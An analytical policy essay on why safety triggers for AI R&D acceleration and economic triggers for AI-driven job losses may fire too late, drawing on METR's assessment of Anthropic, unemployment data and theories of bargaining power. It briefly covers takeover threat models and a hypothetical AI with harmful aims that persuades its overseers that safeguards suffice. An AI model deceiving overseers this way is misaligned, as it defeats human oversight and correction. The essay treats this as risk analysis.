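In a November 10, 2026 filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In an October 26 version of the filing, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In another version a week later, it added that this had already occurred. Measurements of finished models are always late because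 the research behind those models is already over.

Five days before the announcement, METR published its own findings from eleven weeks at the company, where its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on tests, computing power and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the old rate, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the central estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

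If a dangerous ability sped up by the same factor, the threshold would have to be much lower. With the earlier 4-month doubling time and 12-month lead time, the trigger is 1/8 of the dangerous level. A speed-up of 1.4 would lower it to about 1/18, a speed-up of 1.9 to about 1/52, and a speed-up of 3, which METR would not find surprising, to 1/512. A fixed threshold that looked cautious in 2025 could have become far too high within a year.

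METR's findings also show how long a rule can stay close to triggering. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. Almost four months passed between July 15 and Anthropic's announcement, long enough for one doubling at the slower pace in the example and nearly two at the faster one.

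Outsiders also can't easily check forecasts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help competitors. The company that makes a forecast also bears the burden of acting on it, which gives it a reason to expect slow progress. Independent forecasters can be wrong too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

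Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a much more dramatic forecast. By a simple extrapolation, AI's speedup of AI research could lead to superintelligence within a year if the gains compound. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. She reasons that AI progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have sped up the researchers by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

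Cotra stresses that her figures are very uncertain, but compounding would be a serious problem for any trigger. Suppose safeguards take 12 months and the trigger fires at one eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings away. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, AI reaches the dangerous level in 7 months, and the safeguards come 5 months late. A lower threshold hardly helps if the acceleration starts as soon as the trigger fires, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds 8 months. Real progress would hit physical limits long before the end of that series, but safeguards that take a year would still have to be under way before the acceleration began.

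### Dropping the promise to pause

When a trigger fires too late, the remedy is for the developer to pause, which delays *h* and gives the safeguards time to catch up. As Karnofsky described Anthropic's policy in 2024, the company promised to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safety commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

When the research threshold was met in November, the policy therefore called for other measures. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models have harmful aims, and risk reports with outside review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to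 following them unilaterally". In its filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

These measures may reduce the risk, but they do not guarantee that the safeguards will be ready in time. Security research has no fixed completion date, and development continues in the meantime. When the trigger was met, the policy no longer included the response that would have allowed more time.

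*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down in September. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down unless others do. Anthropic has a reason for this position that follows from the need to have safeguards working before the capability exists. When one developer pauses, it delays the dangerous capability only until a competitor reaches it. If the nearest rival is four months behind, a year-long pause delays the world's first dangerous model by four months at most, and the rival may have weaker safeguards.

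The designers of if-then commitments foresaw this problem. Karnofsky and Painter describe "escape clauses" that let a developer continue if a less careful competitor is close to overtaking it, or if the risk in the world is already so high that stopping would make things worse. In Painter's version, a developer that uses the clause must notify the authorities, call for government intervention, and explain the danger to its employees and the public. The promise stays in force until the company publicly invokes the exception, whereas a company that drops the promise no longer has to make that announcement.

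Karnofsky warned in 2024 against expecting voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought regulation would be necessary, and probably international coordination too. A law that bound every major developer would remove much of the competitive reason to keep racing, at least within the countries that enforced it.

### Danger without economic growth

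If companies' own triggers are unreliable, a government might prefer a public statistic that no developer controls. Economic growth is one candidate, since AI powerful enough to be dangerous should also be very useful. But Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth could accelerate too late to serve as a warning, because the point of no return for AI risk could come years before world GDP (total output) speeds up.

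He argues that AI accelerates growth only after it acquires certain abilities and companies put them to wide use. A point of no return would also follow from certain abilities, after a delay. The abilities and the delays may differ, so there is no particular reason to expect both events at the same time.

He then gives reasons the danger might come first. New abilities tend to appear in expensive systems. AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces to transform the economy, but a political faction could benefit from a single brilliant adviser that costs a million dollars a day. Companies also need years to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with harmful aims might succeed without conquering anything, by persuading those in charge that existing safeguards work and that people asking for more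 are paranoid.

Kokotajlo also gives a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this. World output was still following its ancient trend, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Someone who watched only world output would have noticed the change about 150 years late.

He calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that the point of no return could coincide with faster growth or come years after it. He also describes the colonial comparison as far from perfect and warns against relying heavily on it. One objection he considers is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that growth would accelerate only once AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that those tasks might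 already include enough to cause a disaster. This only partly answers the objection, because the 30% is a guess.

If there is a fair chance that the danger comes before the growth, a safety trigger tied to GDP has a fair chance of failing completely, so the argument against using one doesn't have to be conclusive. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator. Share prices can move before output does because investors try to anticipate growth, but they also move for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

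### Waiting for evidence

Many academics, executives and politicians reject early triggers and call for "evidence-based policy". Transformer reported a surge of such calls during the debate over SB 1047, often from people who doubted that AI would ever cause a catastrophe. They could point out that no AI system had yet helped an amateur build a biological weapon or carried out a catastrophic cyberattack. On this view, governments should not impose costs to prevent harms that nobody has seen.

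Transformer replies that the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, also said that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But evidence can also come from tests, which show what models can do before anyone misuses them. A group of prominent researchers who favored evidence-based policy proposed a plan for deciding in advance how to respond to possible findings. Transformer notes that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. Much of the dispute is therefore about which evidence should count and how strong it must be.

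Under Karnofsky's cost test, a safeguard is worthwhile if it reduces the expected damage by more than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful AI. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would reliably prevent a disaster that does $100 billion in damage. It is worthwhile if the chance of that disaster is above 1%, so nearly 99 of every 100 alarms could be false. If the delay to useful products raised the cost to $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 20%. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to act, because they value the delayed products differently.

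The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2024 that research on how AI might cause such disasters had not yet produced a detailed public report on any of his tripwires. He also expected many then-current tests and safeguards to look misguided after another year or two. A law that fixed them in place could force companies to spend heavily on the wrong protections. Repeated false alarms might also make people less willing to respond to a real one, much as Bostrom fears that a premature pause would discredit later pauses.

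Supporters of early action answer that waiting for better analysis has drawbacks too. Developers build larger models without waiting for a full study of the risks, so Karnofsky thinks they shouldn't wait for one to plan safeguards either. Some precautions also protect against many dangers. Strong security for model weights would help against weapons, cyberattacks and risks no one has thought of yet, so the work would not be wasted if a forecast about one of them proved wrong. Transformer proposes that governments require companies to write and follow if-then commitments now but leave the details open until researchers know more. The slow work of legislation would then be finished before any tripwire was crossed.

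Another option is to make society more resilient instead of restricting AI. Karnofsky notes that strict controls on key materials and technologies, such as made-to-order DNA, might make biological weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. In the formula, such controls raise *D*, the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. Quadrupling *D* would delay the danger by two doublings, or 8 months if ability doubles every 4 months. These measures work even against stolen models and careless developers, an advantage over company safeguards. But governments need time to write the controls and suppliers need time to apply them, so relying on resilience is also a reason to start early.

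Waiting makes more sense for harms that build up through many small incidents. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments fit these harms poorly, because the harms are hard to predict and people can often respond as they appear. Job losses spread across thousands of employers are closer to this kind of harm than to a stolen weapon design, so waiting is more reasonable for them if someone notices the losses in time.

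## How late economic triggers fire

Noticing job losses in time depends largely on official statistics. The plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alex Bores would measure disruption from AI in different ways, and Anthropic's gives the most specific numbers.

### Three proposals

Anthropic sorts its measures into three tiers, which apply when unemployment is about 5%, about 10%, or above its historical peak. It makes unemployment the "primary trigger" because people understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the labor market. The first tier covers an economy that looks normal while AI makes some skills less valuable. It includes training grants and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take one that pays less. At about 10%, the government would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people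 whose benefits had run out or who had searched for a first job without success.

In the third tier, the government would replace the incomes of a large share of the workforce for long periods. Anthropic lists possible taxes and payments for this tier but isn't ready to recommend any. It also gives no figure for the historical peak in unemployment. The highest monthly US rate since 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020, while economists estimate that the rate was about 25% in 1933.

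OpenAI would first make sure that existing programs such as unemployment insurance and food assistance can handle a surge, then add automatic expansions of support. The business news site Quartz reports that these expansions would need no new legislation and would wind down as the labor market recovered. OpenAI's summary does not specify the thresholds, and *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

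Any one of three conditions could start Bores's AI dividend: a sustained decline in labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, or a rapid AI-driven rise in productivity without matching job growth. He sets no numerical thresholds and does not list unemployment. According to his policy memo, quoted by Axios, payments begin when AI "meaningfully displaces American workers", so a later law would have to define "meaningfully".

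### From capability to payment

All of these triggers come near the end of a long chain of events that begins when an AI system becomes able to do some kind of work. Employers may then take years to adopt it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a "patient" group of experts who expect adoption to take decades, because companies have to reorganize their work around AI, and even if a system is right 99% of the time, someone may still have to check everything it produces. An "alarmed" group expects employers to adopt AI much faster, because it is cheaper than staff and can work around the clock.

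Companies that adopt AI can start by hiring less instead of laying people off. If a tenth of a company's staff quit or retire each year, it can shrink by a tenth a year by not replacing them. The people it would have hired may find other jobs, keep searching or stay in school, and only those who keep searching add to unemployment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) then has to identify the unemployed through a monthly survey, which asks a sample of households about one particular week. It generally counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for work in the past four weeks. Publication takes about three more weeks. *The Employment Situation* (BLS, 2026), for example, gave the October figures on November 6.

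Sometimes the data a trigger needs are late or missing. According to the staffing firm Robert Half, a 43-day government shutdown in the fall of 2025 delayed the November jobs report. That report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), compared November's unemployment rate with September's because the shutdown had prevented the October survey. A trigger that required three consecutive months of data would have had to start counting again.

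Revisions add more uncertainty, though less for unemployment than for other indicators. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that BLS cut its estimate of job growth in September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000. That estimate comes from a survey of employers, while the unemployment rate comes from the household survey and usually changes little after publication, which is an advantage for a trigger. Productivity and the labor share depend on national accounts that statisticians may revise for years, so Bores's productivity condition would be harder to apply promptly.

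A trigger that applies only to disruption caused by AI also requires somebody to establish the cause, which could take longer than all the statistical work. Tawil cites a Stanford study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that the wider economy may explain the decline, because it began immediately after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, before companies knew how to use such systems. More than three years after that release, economists still disagreed about the cause.

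Individual workers can face the same problem of proof. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes OpenAI for proposing extra help for "industry-specific displacement" and compares the idea to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal program whose strict eligibility rules shut out many workers. A trigger based on total unemployment avoids this problem, but it also fires in recessions unrelated to AI.

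After the data cross the threshold, the government still has to get the money to people. The old state computer systems that delayed emergency benefits in the pandemic also made billions of dollars in improper payments, according to Anthropic. Governments can modernize these systems before a crisis, but they have to spend the money while unemployment is low. The Argument observes that long waits for benefits have dropped out of the headlines only because fewer people now need the system.

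### How existing triggers have performed

The United States has had an automatic trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* concludes that this program, Extended Benefits, has done very little in recessions because its trigger requirements are flawed. Congress has instead passed temporary expansions nine times, although the trigger was supposed to make such emergency laws unnecessary.

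The program's basic trigger fires when, over a 13-week period, at least 5% of the workers covered by a state's unemployment insurance claim regular benefits and that share is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. That share leaves out unemployed people who haven't claimed or whose regular benefits have run out. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 BLS finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. If only a quarter of a state's unemployed were claiming, unemployment would have to approach 20% before the share reached 5%.

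The second condition turns the program off when high unemployment lasts. Suppose the share of workers claiming benefits jumps from 3% to 6% and stays there. After two years, the share is no higher than in the recent past, so the basic trigger is no longer met even though workers' prospects have not improved. This may be tolerable in a short recession, but it would be a serious defect if AI permanently reduced demand for workers.

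States can also adopt optional triggers, including one based on a three-month average unemployment rate of at least 6.5%, so workers in two states with equally high unemployment may get different help. Anthropic says the program's triggers "can fire late and unevenly" and suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

A better-designed trigger can fire much sooner. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people stimulus payments once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. This test, now known as the Sahm rule, responds to a change in unemployment instead of a fixed level, so it can fire within months of the start of a recession. But it occasionally gives false alarms. It fired in the summer of 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3%, although the economy was still growing.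 Part of the increase came from new workers entering the labor market faster than employers hired them.

A trigger fixed at 10% unemployment would rarely cause a false alarm, but it can miss most of a crisis. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, 22 months after the Great Recession began and four months after it ended.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system that can replace many office workers appears in month 0, when unemployment is 4%. Employers begin to adopt it 12 months later, and unemployment then rises by 0.3 percentage points a month. It reaches 10% in month

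12 + (10 − 4) / 0.3 = 32.

The government publishes that figure in month 33. If agencies then need three months to start payments, people receive the first money in month 36, three years after the capability appeared. In the earlier notation, *c* is 32, *m* is 1 and *L* is 3.

Someone who lost a job in month 13 and qualified for the 26 weeks of unemployment benefits that most states offer would exhaust them around month 19. They would then wait about 17 months for the new payments. Extended Benefits would cover at most 20 weeks of that time.

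Other triggers would fire earlier or later on the same path, assuming for the 6.5% trigger that a state's unemployment matches the national rate.

| Trigger | Month in which the data meet it | Unemployment that month |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | 15 | 4.9% |
| Three-month average of 6.5% (optional for Extended Benefits) | 22 | 7.0% |
| Above 5.5% for two quarters (Schatz's plan) | 23 | 7.3% |
| 10% (Anthropic's second tier) | 32 | 10.0% |
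| Above the 2020 peak of 14.8% (Anthropic's third tier) | 49 | 15.1% |

If the third tier used the 1933 peak of about 25% instead, it would begin in month 83. The threshold matters far more here than how quickly the data are published. Replacing the 10% threshold with the Sahm rule would save 17 months, while publishing the data two weeks sooner would save only two weeks. The Sahm rule would also fire in ordinary recessions, so lawmakers would have to be willing to spend money in those recessions too.

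Unemployment also keeps rising while agencies prepare. If it rises by *r* points a month and the threshold is *T*, it will stand at

*T* + *r* × (*m* + *L*)

when the payments begin. At 0.3 points a month, that is 11.2%. At one point a month, unemployment would reach 10% in month 18 but 14% by the time anyone was paid. Slow payment systems therefore do the most damage when jobs disappear quickly.

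AI would keep improving during those months. An ability that doubled every 4 months, as in the earlier safety example, would be 256 times its original level by month 32. By the time the policy began in response to job losses from early systems, employers would already be deciding what to do with much stronger ones.

### What the unemployment rate misses

The example assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another. If half of them left the labor force instead, unemployment would reach 10% in month 49 rather than month 32. By then, about 11 of every 100 workers would have lost their jobs, compared with 6 in the original example.

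A 10% unemployment trigger might never fire if many of the people who lost jobs left the labor force, because they would not count as unemployed. In November 2026, unemployment was 4.0% and labor force participation was 61.8%. If unemployment rose by 2 percentage points and participation fell by 4, about 14 million fewer people would have jobs, but unemployment would be only 6% and the trigger would not fire. If unemployment instead rose to 10% and participation stayed the same, the trigger would fire, although the drop in employment would be smaller, at about 10 million people.

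Weaker hiring may also do little to raise measured unemployment, as when young people who can't find a first job return to school. Even if they keep looking and the trigger fires, longer unemployment benefits may not reach them. Equitable Growth notes that many entry-level workers lack the earnings history to qualify, and that state systems typically exclude freelance and gig workers.

The unemployment rate doesn't measure the income people lose when they keep their jobs but their wages fall behind prices. It also doesn't measure the labor share, which can fall even while wages rise if profits rise faster. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share alongside unemployment. But its tiers have thresholds only for unemployment, so it's unclear what a government should do if the other measures worsen first.

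A trigger with a fixed labor-share threshold could fire because of changes that began decades ago. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive AI-driven growth and finds no decisive evidence of it. It rates seven indicators as neutral, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. One of the two strong indicators is the share of income that goes to capital, which rises as the labor share falls. But capital's share was already rising before modern AI, and the lab compares current data with a trend held flat from 2010, so the continuation of an older trend can be rated as strong evidence.

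### The numbers in late 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.6% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, moving further from every threshold in the proposals even though AI was advancing quickly. That month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Other parts of the same jobs report looked much weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, while economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell partly because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 that month, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Over the year, the labor force shrank by 1 million. If those people had kept looking for work without finding it, unemployment would have been about 4.6%, the same as a year earlier.

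Most of them probably did not leave because of AI. WBHM's *The U.S. added just 64,000 jobs in November*, a report on the 2025 figures, points to retiring baby boomers and the government's crackdown on immigration. One economist Rainey quotes called the new report "awesomely strong", since most people who wanted work already had it. Over 12 months, hourly wages rose 3% and prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought about 0.7% less. That drop may also have little to do with AI.

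These figures create a problem for Bores's first condition. Participation could decline for years because the population is aging, and the dividend would then start even if AI had displaced no workers. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by counting only people aged 25 to 54, but they would then miss many of the youngest workers, who may lose their jobs first.

AI can raise employment at first. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, when construction firms also added 8,000. Building data centers requires workers, though the systems inside them may later replace other workers. An economic trigger could therefore move away from its threshold during a construction boom, while the capacity to automate grows.

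Economists do not expect a sudden economic collapse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy groups, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but expected only small declines in labor force participation, in line with the aging of the population, and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

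If these forecasts are right, a 10% trigger may never fire because of AI, and the policy behind it will cost little. The survey also covered a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Experts expected much larger economic effects in that scenario, including a large fall in participation. The economists gave it a 14% chance, but the survey closed nine months before METR published its estimate. The policies exist mainly for this less likely case, in which a trigger based only on unemployment could miss people who had stopped looking for work.

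### When slow adoption makes the delay harmless

People in Tawil's patient group can accept every step in this argument and still see little reason to worry. If companies take decades to adopt AI, unemployment will rise slowly, and a delay of a few months will hardly matter. At 0.1 points a month, unemployment in the example would reach 10% in month 72 and be only 10.4% when payments began. Lawmakers would have years to notice and change a badly chosen threshold.

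History gives this view some support. An article in The Argument cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that industrial robots lowered employment between 1990 and 2007. Displaced workers generally found other jobs, so there was no mass unemployment. The article also finds no mass disruption from AI so far, and recommends repairing unemployment insurance instead of designing programs specifically for AI. A repaired system would help whatever caused the next shock, without anyone having to prove that AI was responsible.

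Even if companies adopt AI gradually, job losses may be sudden. Companies could spend years learning to use AI while keeping most of their staff, then cut jobs at the same time when sales fall. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses related to automation occur in the first year of recessions. Suppose automation raised unemployment by 6 points over ten years. Spread evenly, that would be 0.05 points a month. If 90% of the increase came in one year, unemployment would rise by 0.45 points a month, nine times as fast. If a trigger fired four months late, unemployment would rise another 1.8 points during the delay, instead of 0.2.

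A slow-moving national average can also hide the collapse of a single occupation. If all 1.7 million workers in one occupation lost their jobs and kept looking for work, national unemployment would rise from 4% to about 5%, too little to reach Anthropic's second tier. The Argument describes how automation hurt the telephone operators who held the jobs at the time, while later generations found other work. Slow change does less to protect people who have spent 20 years in a career than people who have yet to choose one.

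For compensation, the delay is fairly harmless if job losses are gradual, spread across many occupations and cushioned by benefits that are available from the first day. If adoption began 36 months after the capability instead of 12, unemployment in the example would reach 10% in month 56. People would wait longer for the trigger but also keep their paychecks longer. Under Premise 3, the longer wait is safe only if they also keep their power to demand a share of AI's gains. If that power depends on whether employers *could* replace them, slow adoption would mean that the public's bargaining power fell for two more years while unemployment was still at 4%.

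## Bargaining power and promises to share later

When a distributive trigger fires, the people who owe the money can refuse to pay. Under premise 3, the public can count on payment only if it can impose serious losses on those who refuse.

A group's bargaining power depends on how much the other side would lose by refusing its demands, compared with agreeing to them. If a strike would cost a factory owner $5 million and the raise the workers want would cost $3 million, they will probably get it. But if the owner could replace them all for $1 million, they probably won't.

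People sometimes get what they ask for without bargaining power. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to share some of AI's gains, but an owner who pays out of goodwill can stop without suffering for it. Being in need doesn't give a group this power either, and often weakens its position. A striker with two weeks of savings has to settle sooner than one with six months. Having a voice is also not the same as having bargaining power. A government that consults citizens about a tax can ignore their answers unless they can vote that government out.

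Work and taxes give people economic leverage. Elections let them threaten to vote politicians out, which helps pensioners keep their benefits long after they stop working. Military service also gives people leverage. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues note that states extended political rights partly because they needed motivated armies drawn from the whole population. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders.

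The last source of bargaining power is disruption, from boycotts and blockades to revolution. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), even dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but obedient AI could end that dependence.

### A promise that nobody will keep

Suppose that sharing AI's gains would cost the owners of AI companies $20 billion a year. Refusing today would cost them $30 billion a year in strikes and unrest. But AI is replacing workers quickly, and in three years refusing would cost them only $10 billion a year.

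The owners offer to pay $20 billion a year, starting in year three. The promise costs them nothing now and ends the unrest. When year three arrives, paying costs $20 billion and refusing costs $10 billion, so they refuse. They may have made the promise sincerely, but they (or their successors) now face different costs.

In the earlier unemployment example, the 10% trigger also produced its first payment after three years. If the cost of refusing falls steadily from 30 to 10 over those three years, it drops below 20 after a year and a half. The public can no longer compel payment after that time, *q*, so even annual payments that began today would stop then.

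The public would do better to demand payment now. The owners would rather hand over $25 billion in cash or shares than face a year of unrest that costs them $30 billion. That is much less than they promised, but people would actually receive it, and if the owners later wanted to renege, they would have to take it back rather than just withhold it.

An institution can also help by keeping it costly for the owners to refuse. If a court could fine them $15 billion a year for breaking the promise, refusing in year three would cost them $25 billion, so they would pay. But the court must be hard to remove. If the owners could get it abolished for $5 billion, breaking the promise would cost them only $15 billion that year, so they would abolish the court and refuse to pay.

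### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, apply similar reasoning to the nineteenth century. They ask why rich people who controlled the government would give the vote to poor people who were likely to tax them. They argue, there and in a 2006 book, that the vote made a promise to share later credible.

In their model, a rich elite sets taxes and a poor majority can sometimes revolt. At the start of each period, both sides learn whether a revolution is feasible. Revolting would usually leave the poor worse off, but a war or a depression may change that. A revolution would destroy some of the country's capital and give the rest to the poor. The elite would lose everything, so it makes concessions whenever the threat is real. It can redistribute money while keeping power, or it can extend the vote.

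When there is no threat, the elite pays nothing. The poor know this, so they expect transfers only now and in future crises. Let *x* be the largest transfer the elite can make in one period, *p* the chance of a threat in any later period, and *d* the present value of one dollar received next period. As long as the elite keeps power, its transfers are worth at most

*x* × [1 + *dp* / (1 − *d*)].

If the poor have the vote, they can set taxes in quiet periods too, and the transfers are worth *x* / (1 − *d*).

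Suppose *x* is 10 and *d* is 0.9. Transfers are worth 100 to the poor if they have the vote, but only 19 if they don't and *p* is 10%. If the poor would gain 50 from a revolution, an offer worth 19 won't stop them, so the elite has to extend the vote. If *p* is 50%, transfers without the vote are worth 55, which is enough for the elite to keep power. The elite has to extend the vote when *p* is below about 44%.

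A group that can often threaten unrest may be less likely to win the right to vote, because its constant pressure makes the elite's promises to share believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, got a welfare state under Bismarck while the old elite kept control.

With AI, *p* might fall toward zero. A promise of permanent transfers would then be worth only this period's payment of 10.

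Threats can also fade because people adapt. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026), a sharp fall in living standards makes revolt possible, but people slowly get used to the lower standard. If they adapt halfway in 1.4 to 3.1 years, the opportunity to revolt ends after roughly four to nine years. Ova supports this with only a handful of revolutions, including those of 1789 and 1917, so the range is rough. In the earlier unemployment example, a trigger set at the 2020 peak fired about three years after job losses began, and much of the opportunity could have passed by then.

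### How well the history fits

Britain's reforms followed unrest, as the model would predict. The Reform Act of 1832 came after two decades of it, from the Luddite riots to the Swing Riots of 1830. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the act of 1867, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In Sweden, conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918 amid an economic crisis and mass protests.

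Redistribution followed. British taxes rose from 8.1% of national product in 1867 to 18.8% in 1927, though the First World War surely contributed. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

Acemoglu and Robinson mainly study four countries and rely heavily on historians' judgments, so their test is fairly weak. They acknowledge that the American evidence is more mixed. Ova cites a broader study by Aidt and Jensen, who found that European franchise extensions between 1820 and 1938 tracked the threat of revolution.

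Party competition is one rival explanation. In 1866, the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal reform bill. The next year he passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where his party was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election, though Acemoglu and Robinson concede that this doesn't prove Disraeli had no hope of winning it.

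Another theory is that the middle class supported extending the vote because it wanted poorer voters as allies in taxing the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign of this in Britain, where many politicians feared that the poor would tax the middle class as well. The rich may instead have accepted universal suffrage once a growing, better-paid working class had made it less costly to them. If so, AI could make elites less willing to share by making incomes more unequal.

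The most important rival explanation for premise 3 is that values changed, because this could lead an elite to share without any threat. Acemoglu and Robinson object that Enlightenment ideas had circulated for decades before most of the reforms. But they accept that changed values explain women's suffrage in Britain. The suffragettes bombed railway stations but never came close to starting a revolution, and giving women the vote did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. Goodwill may therefore be enough when a concession costs the elite little, but sharing AI's gains on a large scale would cost them much more.

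The vote does not guarantee redistribution either. In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues list reasons redistribution may not follow. The rich may capture a democracy, its policies may favor the middle class, or new opportunities may benefit some formerly excluded people much more than others.

Some governments have also shared wealth immediately. In 1949, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland, and Taiwan began a reform that covered about a quarter of its own. Both governments feared a communist uprising. Families that owned their fields did not have to rely on the government's promises. Neither country became a democracy until much later, but both remained relatively equal.

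### When institutions stop needing people

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the threat of revolution always returns eventually. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could remove that threat permanently, even without a sudden jump in ability or an AI system that seeks power.

Kulveit and his colleagues start from two ways people keep institutions serving them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions can't function without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, so companies must produce much of what they want. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools.

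AI could weaken the bargaining power of both workers and citizens, even if nobody intends it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to automated competitors, and a country that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. As people become less necessary, strikes become less effective and governments have less reason to respond to citizens. Automated police would not refuse to act against a crowd, and AI surveillance might let a state stop protests before they grow.

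These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that speed up automation, and public payments can leave people dependent on the state.

The paper distinguishes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain food, land or energy, from relative disempowerment, in which they may live well on investments or public payments while losing control over the economy. Growth and incomes could look healthy throughout relative disempowerment, so most economic triggers would not fire. Kulveit and his colleagues propose measuring influence more directly, such as by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

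Their argument is mostly theoretical, and critics have challenged several steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while AI still needed human help, people would keep some of their leverage.

Another essay, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the capital and that governments could easily tax whatever AI systems earned. Its author expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials, and thinks it much less likely that all humans would lose power. But the author accepts that states lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work has no economic value, and Premise 3 depends only on that point. A displaced worker who can't compel payment is in much the same position whether AI systems or a few hundred people hold power.

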